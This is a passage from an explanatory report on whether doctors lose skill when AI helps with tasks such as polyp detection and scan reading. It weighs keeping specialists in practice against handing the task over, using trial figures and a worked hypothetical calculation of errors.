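For both groups, the difference between the first and last columns could be due to chance. A modest loss of skill is still possible, since the plausible range for experienced doctors includes 24% lower odds of finding a polyp. The trial also left out small polyps, which are easier to miss, while the Polish study counted adenomas of any size.

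At Penda, officers may have learned from the AI tool. The share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers who saw the alerts and stayed at 45–50% among those who didn't. But the officers who saw the alerts still had the tool, so the result doesn't show how they would do without it.

### Keep specialists in practice or hand the task over

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue that losing a skill is not always harmful. If AI reliably spots polyps, doctors can spend more attention on examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do about what they find. They compare this to calculators and autopilot. In their view, it becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills that people need if the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend regular periods of work or simulation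 with the AI switched off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it.

Patients lose a benefit when a useful AI is switched off. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which AI helped doctors at every skill level find more adenomas. It is less certain how much harm a period without AI would do, because no randomised trial has yet shown that AI detection reduces cancers or deaths (*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*).

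A hypothetical example shows how to weigh the two risks. A hospital handles 10,000 cases a year, and its specialists make errors in 4% of cases with AI and 6% without it. If they do 1,000 of those cases without AI to stay in practice, the hospital can expect 1,000 × (6% − 4%) = 20 extra errors a year.

Suppose the specialists never practise, and their error rate without AI rises to 9%. If the AI is unavailable for 100 cases a year, this adds 100 × (9% − 6%) = 3 errors. They also get worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which raises the error rate in the other 9,900 cases from 4% to 4.5% and adds about 50 errors. Practice then does much more good than harm, mostly because it keeps the specialists good at reviewing. But if their reviews hardly improve on the AI, so that the rate would rise only to 4.1%, skipping practice adds about 13 errors in total, and practising does more harm than good.

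Specialists can avoid most of that harm by practising on past cases, with known AI mistakes mixed in. This takes time but puts no patient at risk, and it lets the hospital regularly check whether they can still catch errors. For question A, each doctor and pharmacist might do 20 cases every three months.

Where the AI is clearly better, the hospital should consider handing the task over. People with the final say often make a better system's answers worse, and their time is valuable elsewhere. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each scan. It also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, and cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common. Radiologists still took part, so this was a partial handover. In another trial of 900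 people, a system screened for eye damage from diabetes without a specialist checking its results. It detected 87.2% of cases and cleared 90.7% of the people who did not have the condition.

Both tasks are narrow, and researchers could check the systems' results against later diagnoses or a reference standard. Question B meets much the same conditions. Doctors may never have been very good at it, so the hospital would lose little skill by leaving the predictions to a formula or a model. As evidence builds up, the hospital can also hand over routine parts of question A, such as checking for known interactions.

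Even after a full handover, the hospital needs a way to tell if the system gets worse. For question B, the readmission records are enough. For a task like reading scans, someone has to supply the correct answers for the next test, so the hospital should keep a few specialists in practice or have another hospital's specialists grade the cases. It should arrange this before its own specialists retire, because training replacements takes years and a new model may arrive in three months.
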